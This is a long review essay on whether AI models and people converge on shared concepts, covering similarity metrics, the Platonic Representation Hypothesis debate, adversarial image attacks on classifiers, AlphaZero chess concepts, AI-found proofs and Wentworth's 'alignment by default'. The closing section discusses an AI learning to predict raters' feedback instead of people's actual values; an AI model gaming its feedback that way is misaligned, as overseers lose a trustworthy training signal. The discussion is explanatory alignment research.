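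That kind of naturalness lasts only while people keep using the concept. If the court had ruled the other way, the opposite classification would have predicted the duty just as well. An AI that studies American trade would have good reason to learn whichever classification the court chose, but a learner on another planet would have no reason to form either.

Wentworth might regard the court as merely writing a definition, which he distinguishes from the concept behind it. He took this view of the old American rule that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height, which was changed after aeroplanes made it unworkable. He thought this showed that people are bad at defining their natural concepts and have to revise the definitions when new cases arise. His explanation works better for trees than for property. A bad definition of "tree" doesn't change the trees, but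 before there were aeroplanes, nothing in the land or in people's use of it determined how far up ownership went, so lawmakers had to choose a limit rather than discover one.

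## Do different AI models arrive at the same representations?

Researchers can test convergence by comparing AI models with one another, without involving human concepts. Hundreds of models are available, and anyone with access to a model's internals can record every number in them. Models' representations are similar in their broad groupings and less similar in their details. Researchers still disagree about how to measure this similarity and what causes it.

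### Scoring similarity

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of that input. To compare two networks, researchers measure the distances between representations within each network and check whether they match, for example whether "dog" and "wolf" are close together in both. They don't compare the lists number by number, because the fifth number in one network's list has no particular connection with the fifth in the other's.

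Suppose three models each place six words on a line (real models use thousands of dimensions):

| Model | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Car | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 100 |

The most common local score is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each word, we list its k nearest neighbours in both models and calculate the share that appear on both lists, then average over the words. With k = 1, models A and B agree about all three vehicles but none of the three animals, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. For example, the word nearest to "dog" is "wolf" in A and "cat" in B. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours are the other two animals in both models, and the score is 1. A and B contain the same groups but arrange the animals differently, which lowers the score only when k = 1.

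Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global score, which uses all the distances at once. For each model, we measure every position from the model's average position and multiply the results together for each pair of words i and j. This gives a table of similarities, K for one model and L for the other, and the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which runs from 0 to 1. A and B score 0.95, because the wide gap between animals and vehicles dominates the sums. C differs from A only in placing the bus very far away. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap at k = 1 is perfect, but CKA is only 0.45. Either score can be high while the other is low.

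Rotating or reflecting a model's whole arrangement changes neither score. For example, one model might describe gears by speed and temperature, and another by 0.8 × speed + 0.6 × temperature and 0.6 × speed − 0.8 × temperature. The distances between gears are the same in both models, so the pair gets perfect scores even though the models use different variables. High scores are therefore evidence that models draw on the same information, which is claim 1a in Chan and colleagues' division, but not evidence for discreteness.

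### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate. It proposed that networks with different training data, different objectives and even different kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside, as networks receive only pictures and text.

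Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap with k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 standard tasks resembled one another more closely, while weak models varied. The sample had limited variety, because 49 of the models were small networks with the same design and training objective. Those 49 were trained on different collections of images, so shared architecture is a more obvious explanation for their agreement than shared data.

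The second experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The researchers gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether neighbouring pictures had neighbouring captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that a picture's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten had 1.6 items in common on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

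As Quanta Magazine points out, agreement between vision and language models is stronger evidence of convergence than agreement among vision models, because the two kinds of model can't just have picked up the same quirks from one dataset. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, so the agreement could still partly reflect those choices.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, a network that must perform many tasks has fewer representations that work for all of them. Second, a larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen as they grow. The first cause resembles Wentworth's condition that learners be fairly general-purpose, and Huh and colleagues likewise exempt narrow systems from their claim. For example, the representations in a program that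 predicts protein structures may have little in common with those in one that keeps a car in its lane.

They also give a proof for an idealised world made up of separate events, in which every sensor records each event in its own way and never confuses two of them. Some learners judge how similar two observations are by how often they occur close together in time. With enough data, the similarity of a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

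log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10 per cent of moments, and together in 5 per cent, they appear together five times as often as they would by chance. This ratio is the same whether the moments are recorded in pictures or words, so models trained on either arrive at the same similarities.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the proof for assuming a one-to-one match between events and observations, which real sensors don't provide. Huh and colleagues concede that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Writers also leave out what readers take for granted. A novelist may mention the sky only when it turns green, although a camera records it every time. The proof does show that very different data can in principle lead to the same similarities, and one of Huh and colleagues' examples on real data roughly matched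 its prediction. They found that how often colours occur together in images and how often colour words occur together in text both produce a layout of colours close to the human one.

### Correcting for chance

Two networks with nothing in common can get a high CKA score. If each network independently assigns 1,024 random numbers to each of 1,024 inputs, the score will be about 0.5. With 4,096 random numbers per input, it will be about 0.8. The numbers in a real network are strongly correlated, which lowers the chance score, but wider networks still tend to have higher chance scores. Deeper networks also have more opportunities for a lucky match, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score.

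Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems in 204 pairs of vision and language models. They shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the part of each real score above the level that about 95 per cent of the shuffled scores fell below. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. This difference makes sense, because the overlap expected by chance depends only on k and the number of inputs, not on the size of the network.

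As with models A and C, better models agreed more about which items were neighbours but not about how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local relationships. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

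Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself could have removed the global trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which need not be the layers where the models really agree. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive correlation between model size and CKA (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85). When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families tested.

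This reopens the question without settling it. For one family, rescaling the representations differently, which is a routine preprocessing choice, changed the mid-layer trend from 0.70 to −1.00, so that trend isn't good evidence for or against global convergence. Two of the four families also contained only three sizes of model.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models converge on which items are connected, at every scale, and much less on distances, so the contrast between local and global is the wrong one. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement about links generally grew with model size, much as agreement about neighbours did. When they also required the lengths of the links to match fairly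 closely, only about 6 per cent of the agreement remained. However, Shi and colleagues found that nearly nine tenths of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measurement.

### Millions of pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, models may share nearest neighbours because there are few candidates. If the sample contains one violin and one piano, the piano may be the violin's nearest neighbour in every model simply because nothing else is closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model, again with ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

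The agreement between vision and language was therefore mostly coarse, like that between models A and B. It stayed stable when the researchers kept k at 1 per cent of the collection's size as the collection grew. With a million pictures, better language models agreed more with vision at that coarse scale, but this trend disappeared when only ten neighbours counted. Recent language models also did not follow the original trend when Koepke and colleagues measured the models' ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

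*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by replacing every caption with one for a similar picture. Human judges considered most of the replacements wrong, yet most of the agreement above chance remained, so the score can't be measuring much detail.

Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might explain the missing detail. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved but levelled off between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. When they ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models, but they reached 77 to 85 per cent for pairs within a single category, such as one breed of dog. If the models shared only broad categories,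 the percentage should have been lower within a category.

### Replies to the corrections

Shi and colleagues point out that finding the ten nearest pictures among a million is a much harder test than finding the ten nearest among a thousand, so some decline is due to scale. Koepke and colleagues largely agree, but argue that identical representations would pass the test at every scale.

The rate at which agreement declines is more revealing. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, the collection grew from 256 pictures to 16,384. Each doubling cut the typical overlap by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by about 14 per cent between two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent between two language models that differed only in their random starting points. Models with more in common agreed on finer detail. The similarity-based view predicts this pattern, but the world-based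 view is also compatible with it, because a picture and its caption contain different information about the world.

The choice of captions also matters. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models, including recent ones, with a vision model. On the noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46. On careful, detailed captions it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after another model had shortened them to a tenth of their length. Clean captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement with the vision model had no significant correlation with mathematical ability, which suggests that models converge on knowledge of things people can see and describe, but not on everything that makes them capable.

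Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement, although the language models' representations had between 1,536 and 5,120. We would expect this if the shared part were a small summary. But the analysis used 1,024 captioned pictures, which may not contain much more than 100 dimensions of shared variation, so a larger collection would be a better test.

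With the better captions, overlap between vision and language rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These numbers can reasonably be read as evidence for or against convergence. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, told Quanta Magazine that science looks for universals and that what models share explains more than how they differ. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, says there's a reason people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue, and he finds the differences between models more interesting.

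### Agreement without training

Architecture alone can produce a lot of similarity among language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights scored as more similar to each other than trained ones did. It attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data, and finds that this agreement is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails.

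An untrained network scrambles its input, but two sentences that share nearly all their words will usually still end up closer together than two that share none. Any two untrained networks of the same general design will show this pattern. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues did, doesn't correct for it, because the sentences really are similar. Researchers comparing two language models therefore need untrained models as a second baseline.

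This explanation doesn't apply to pictures and captions. A photograph of a beach and the sentence "children playing in the sand" share no surface features, so scrambling them couldn't make them agree. The agreement between vision and language must come from training, but it is unclear whether it reflects the world or people's choices about what to record.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality directly from agreement between models. It argues that the agreement could reflect spurious correlations unless there is some independent way to establish what a representation is about, and suggests looking at what models use their representations to do. The objection is slightly weaker against the natural abstraction hypothesis than against the Platonic one, because the former specifies in advance that the shared variables should contain information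 at a distance, though none of these experiments measured that information.

### Translating without a dictionary

Similarity scores require matched inputs, such as a picture and its caption. A stricter test is to match two models' representations without matched inputs, using only how the representations are arranged within each model. This can work only if the arrangement is distinctive as well as shared. For example, if both models placed the same six words at the corners of a regular hexagon, the hexagons would line up in several ways, so their shape alone would not show which corner in each model was "dog".

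Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a translator for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole passages of text. It learned to convert one model's embeddings into another's without paired examples of the same passage from both models. One test compared each translated embedding with 8,192 candidates, and the right passage ranked first 99 per cent of the time. Without translation, the right passage ranked about 4,169th on average, no better than chance.

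This result is strong evidence for the weak version of convergence, which concerns similar learners in similar settings. Shared data could explain the whole result, because both models had learned from human writing and the test passages came from the same collection as those used to train the translator.

Matching pictures to text is much harder. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) found that Jha and colleagues' translator generally performed close to chance between vision and language models. Their own method first sorts each model's items into 30 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two patterns most alike. It then rotates one model's arrangement onto the other's and refines the match.

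On average, 15 per cent of captions were closer to a picture than the picture's own caption was. Chance would give 50 per cent, while CLIP, a model trained on 400 million matched pairs, gets 0.06 per cent. This rough match still let the researchers sort pictures into ten categories using only the categories' names. They got 47 per cent right, although nobody had shown the system which pictures went with which words.

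This supports something closer to the middle version of convergence, at a coarse scale. The learners had different kinds of input, and the method also worked when the pictures and captions came from different datasets. Similar architecture alone couldn't explain how the system matched clusters of pictures to clusters of words. But human selection could still explain it, if photographers and writers divide the world in the same way.

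### Molecules and numbers

Models of molecules can learn similar representations even when some are trained on formulas and others on atomic positions. Edamadaka and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the best models had very similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed from one another. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information.

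The first finding is some of the better evidence for the middle version of convergence, because the models had different inputs and architectures and the subject was physics and chemistry. Shared data is still a partial explanation, since many chemical datasets come from similar approximate calculations. The second finding is a reason for caution about similarity scores in general, since models can agree because they have all learned something true or because they have all failed to.

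Numbers can help separate a fact about the world from a human convention. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that all three language models it tested represented a whole number partly by its size and partly by its place on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 10, for instance, 7, 17 and 27 occupy the same place.

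The models could have arrived at these particular circles because people write numbers in base ten, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10. The circles could also reflect something about arithmetic that any learner would discover, since even numbers are even in every culture and circles are a convenient way to add. A good test would be to train the same kind of model on text with every number written in base twelve. If circles of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 appeared and those of 5 and 10 disappeared, circles would be a natural way to represent numbers, but which circles a model learns would depend on how we write numbers.

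### Shared features

Similarity scores don't distinguish a model that represents speed and temperature separately from one that represents two mixtures of them, so testing discreteness requires comparing individual features. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. These neurons show that some features recur, but researchers found them by searching for matches, so the share of each model's features that has a counterpart elsewhere remains unknown from this work.

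Most neurons in a neural network respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these mixtures. It learns a long list of features and rebuilds each of the first network's representations from a few of them. If natural abstractions are discrete and models use them, different sparse autoencoders should learn the same list.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data, and changed only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, different runs shared only 30 per cent of them.

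This disagreement between runs counts against the idea that sparse autoencoders simply read off a model's concepts. It is weaker evidence against the concepts being discrete, because the model never changed and all the disagreement came from the autoencoders. One run might have a single feature for dogs while another has separate features for terriers and spaniels, and both could be describing the same clusters. The disagreement also makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. If two autoencoders on one model share 30 per cent of their features, finding the same figure for two different models would give no reason to think the models differ.

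Shi and colleagues studied a much simpler network in which they could trace where such differences come from. It compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The network can stretch or mix those numbers and undo the change in its final layer without altering its output, so the data can't determine which version it learns. In ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size passed a strict test of whether their distances matched. When training also penalised large weights, pairs passed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. With that much data, the runs kept the same part of the input whichever training method was used.

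In this case, the data determined what information the network learned, and the training method determined how the network stored it. If larger networks behave similarly, two models could learn the same things for Wentworth's reasons but store them in the same variables only because their developers used the same training method. Shi and colleagues' results for larger image classifiers only partly matched those for the simple network. Penalising large weights again made pairs of runs agree, but several other predictions failed.

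### Separating the explanations

Most of these comparisons vary the data, the architecture and the training objective together, or hold all of them nearly fixed. A simulated world would let experimenters change one at a time. They could train pairs of networks on it, then test each pair on the same new scenes to see whether its networks agree more than untrained ones do.

| Training for the two networks | If the world produces the agreement | If shared selection of data does | If shared architecture does |
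|---|---|---|---|
| Very different architectures, same scenes | High | High | Low |
| Same architecture, scenes selected by unrelated rules | High | Low | High |
| Same architecture, separate streams of pure noise | Low | Low | High |

The results would probably be mixed, so the experimenters should record the level of detail at which the models stop agreeing, as well as a single score. Models with different architectures might share broad categories even if they differed on finer distinctions.

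The experimenters would also know what there is to find, as in the test of convergence that Wentworth proposed. In a simulated gearbox, they could check whether the networks had stored the gears' shared speed, and whether it was stored separately from the temperature. They could then connect the casing to a bearing whose wear depends on both speed and temperature, retrain the networks, and see whether all the networks switched to the same mixture of the two.

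## Does agreement last as systems grow more capable or are pushed to extremes?

Most evidence that people and AI models agree comes from ordinary inputs, such as photographs, captions and everyday words. That agreement could break down if a model became much more capable and replaced the concept it shared with people. It could also break down if someone searched for inputs on which people and the model disagree, or for whatever input scores highest on the model's version of the concept.

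The main positions predict different outcomes. If the world determines the concept, a more capable learner should track it more closely, and a search for disagreements should find fewer of them. If agreement comes from similarity among learners, as in the convergent evolution account, it should last only while they share the relevant features, and a determined search should find where they differ. If powerful AI thinks in foreign concepts, greater capability should itself make an AI's concepts less like people's, though perhaps not less like those of other AIs.

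### A search for disagreement

Near-perfect agreement can hide a large difference, as in a quieter version of the gear with 100 patches. The gear's speed still has a variance of 1, but the rattle in each patch has a typical size of 0.01. A person estimates the speed by averaging the readings. A machine takes the same average, then adds 50 times the gap between the averages of the odd-numbered and even-numbered patches. On ordinary gears this gap is close to zero, so the two estimates have a correlation of 0.995, and the person and machine agree on whether the gear is fast 97 times in 100.

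Suppose somebody raises every odd-numbered reading by 0.01 and lowers every even-numbered reading by the same amount. The person's average stays the same, but the machine's estimate rises by a full unit, enough to make it call about two thirds of slow gears fast. No change is larger than a reading's normal rattle. Random changes of the same size would typically move the machine's estimate by only 0.1, so testing with random noise would not reveal the problem.

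Image classifiers have a similar weakness, with pixels in place of patches, so a barely altered picture of an apple can be classified as a toaster. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, explain that an attacker can use such adversarial images to get the label they want. Researchers first described these images in 2013, and they still fool large modern models. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that even without an attacker, adjusting an image until a classifier rates it as apple-like as possible leads away from what people mean by an apple.

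An image that fools one model often fools others with different architectures, but rarely fools people as much. Models therefore share some mistakes that people don't make, as we would expect if they had a feature in common that people lack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that this feature is how classifiers learn. A classifier usually learns from still, sharp, labelled pictures, whereas a person sees an object as a stream of views that vary in distance and blur, while the eyes constantly jitter. They therefore took pictures 32 pixels wide, made copies at 16, 8 and 4 pixels, added noise and small shifts to every version, and trained a network to classify all the versions together. The equivalent for the gear would be to average neighbouring patches in pairs, which erases the odd-even pattern. They also combined the predictions of several layers, because when an attack made the final layer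 label a dog as a car, earlier layers still mostly classified it as a dog.

They then let an attacker change each pixel by up to 3 per cent of the brightness range. The classifier still labelled about 72 per cent of pictures correctly in a test with ten categories, and 48 per cent in a test with 100. Many of the changes that fooled it made sense to people. For example, the attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants depend on an architecture that treats different scales consistently.

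A later evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), weakens this conclusion. Standard attacks follow the slope of a classifier's score to find the most damaging change to an image. Zhang and colleagues found that the new method's randomness and voting had made this slope misleading without removing the weak points. They designed attacks against a version with simpler voting, averaged out the randomness, and then tested the resulting images on the full classifier. Accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent with ten categories and from 48 to 14 per cent with 100. Some of the successful changes were interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not.

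The architecture therefore changed what the easiest attacks looked like without giving the classifier the human concept. It may also have contributed less to the interpretable changes than it seems to have. Ordinary classifiers also produced recognisable pictures when Fort and Lakshminarayanan built the attack from changes at several resolutions. Those classifiers must already have contained much of what people mean by "mountain", along with a sensitivity to patterns that people ignore. This is more favourable to the natural abstraction hypothesis than the toaster-like apples suggest, but an optimiser with an unrestricted search can still exploit the extra sensitivity.

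### Better vision models and the primate brain

For years, vision models that were better at recognising objects also matched primate brains better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend had reversed. They measured how well each model's internal numbers predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that monkeys use to recognise objects. The match improved until models reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity. Models more accurate than that did worse. In another set of recordings, a 2023 model that was better than people at the recognition test predicted the neurons no better than a model from 2019.

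Linsley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that drove each model's decision. A network trained on adversarial images matched people's choices best. More accurate models relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks.

A watermark helps predict a label only because of how people collected the pictures, so a defender of the hypothesis could say that these models learned quirks of the dataset rather than better concepts. If so, more varied training data should improve the match with the neurons. But among the more accurate models, data diversity, size and architecture didn't explain which ones matched best. Training models to rely on the parts people had highlighted did improve the match, so networks can evidently learn to recognise objects more as we do, though improving their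 scores on the usual tests doesn't bring this about.

Other studies have found that more capable models don't match human judgements more closely. According to *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), larger models agreed less well with human perception of distorted pictures, and standard techniques for helping networks generalise reduced the agreement further. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks that learned to distinguish as few as eight broad categories matched human similarity judgements better than every other model tested, including leading large ones. People may mostly compare broad kinds when they judge how alike two pictures are. If so, learning finer distinctions could make a model more capable while making its similarity judgements less like people's.

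The result also depends on how agreement is measured. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) used human brain scans and found that, on one common measure, the best models predicted activity in almost every visual area at least as well as one person's brain predicts another's. Once models reach that level, a score that stops rising is not evidence that they are becoming less like us.

Comparing individual mistakes is a stricter test. Raw agreement rises automatically with accuracy. Two observers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of pictures, even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites studies that corrected for this and found that people and models remained inconsistent on individual pictures even as larger models got better at handling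 unfamiliar kinds of image.

These results count against the idea that better vision models will automatically see as we do. They are weaker evidence about convergence in general, because classifiers are narrow learners and Wentworth's prediction is about general-purpose ones. Better models also tend to resemble one another more, at least in which inputs they represent as nearest neighbours, so vision could be an early case of agreement among AIs but not between AIs and humans.

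### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Even if capable AIs form concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them, as claim 1c in the 2023 division predicts for general-purpose learners. Chess is a good test of this because programs have played better than any human for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. Human selection of training data can't explain that overlap, although people invented the game.

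The overlap may not extend to everything that makes a program strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the model's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in its deeper ones.

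Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers at the same step of the two lines, a candidate concept is a list of weights v such that

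v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, with the weights kept as small as possible in total so that most of them are zero.

Many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each one, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest, because patterns from human games described them at least as well, which left fewer than one in 50 of the original candidates.

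Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
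| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but with that mix of rises and falls it must be at least 0.3, so the evidence for a real gain is weaker than the reported error implies.

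The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players would be less prone to it. They call the result a proof of concept.

One puzzle suggests that the players were learning new uses for familiar ideas. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square immediately. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade players normally avoid. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but combining it with this kind of sacrifice was new. The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues,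 also describes cases in which grandmasters named AlphaZero's move but gave it too little weight and did not choose it.

This supports the view that people and AlphaZero use mostly the same chess concepts, and that people can learn at least some of the unfamiliar ways AlphaZero combines them. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn from a few examples.

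### Can people absorb AI-found proofs?

In a much harder problem from mathematics, as in the chess puzzle, an AI combined familiar ideas in a new way. In October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts who unpacked the proof found hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

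The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which followed in November, is much harder to assess. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The proof is correct, but McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that no human has read it through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

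That doesn't mean the proof rests on foreign concepts. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge made the proof long partly as a joke and expects most of it to be unnecessary. The proof may be closer to Ben's coded record of the gear's speed, which contained everything Ann wanted in a form she couldn't use. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI proofs have not given people insight or understanding. The October proof is a counterexample, and a few weeks is too short to judge the November one.

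Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why this takes time. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush past the new idea, or even obscure it. Human authors tend to show where they struggled, for example with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which helps readers see where to slow down. Even for human work, mathematicians can take many years to replace a theorem's first proof with the right one. Tao also notes that AI models learned from theories that people had spent centuries refining, so it is unsurprising that their proofs use human concepts.

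Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, measured the difference in a simpler setting. They asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had already established, and compared the citations in each proof with those in a standard English edition. They calculated the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of citations they shared by the number of distinct citations across both. Proofs from separate runs of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average overlap of 0.68, but their overlap with the human proofs was only 0.37. About 40 per cent of the model's citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13 per cent in the human proofs.

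Much of this gap arises because the model's proofs were more detailed. They cited nearly twice as many items as the human proofs, so the overlap would have been only about 0.53 even if the model had cited everything in the human version. Li and colleagues judged that about 27 per cent of the model's proofs took a genuinely different route. This share rose from 10 per cent for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69 per cent for those with the longest. They had only one set of human proofs, so they couldn't measure how much two human mathematicians would have differed.

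Newer models moved in different directions. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route for 7 per cent of the propositions, and GPT-6 Astra for 35 per cent. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems barely changed its citations. Still, all these proofs use only Euclid's own materials, so a patient reader could follow them.

Chess and mathematics have clear standards of success, which most human concepts lack. Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer because AlphaZero wins. If an AI called an arrangement fair and people disagreed, we could not tell from the disagreement alone whether the AI had noticed something they had missed or learned a different concept of fairness.

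Clear standards also make a concept easier to protect from optimisation pressure. AI models have searched very hard for proofs that pass a checker, and the results are still proofs. But mathematicians also want proofs that help them understand. Solving problems was long a rough measure of understanding because the two usually went together. Tao warns that this measure may fail once people optimise for it, and a verified proof that nobody can explain is an example. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but no one has a comparable test for whether it helps people understand, or for whether an arrangement is fair.

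## Which arguments about AI alignment need which claim

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope that ordinary training could produce an AI that wants what people want. Wentworth (2020) made this argument in *Alignment By Default*, before he split the hypothesis into three claims. He argued that a learner trained only to predict will form a simple internal concept of human values, and that later training on people's feedback will pick out that concept as the AI's goal.

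### Alignment by default

Good prediction alone does not guarantee the first step, since an AI that simulated every particle could predict people without a concept of their values. But real neural networks often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a single direction in their activations. Wentworth thought this was because "tree" is a natural abstraction. He expected "human" to be one too, and people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple concept of human values.

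The second step is harder, because any data on what people want is only a proxy. Ratings show which answers the raters liked, which aren't always the ones that were good for them. An AI could therefore learn to predict the ratings themselves. Wentworth hoped that if the ratings were noisy, it would be easier for the AI to use its existing concept of human values than to model the rating process. The data would have to be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how people produce ratings, and he warned that it might be impossible to meet both conditions.

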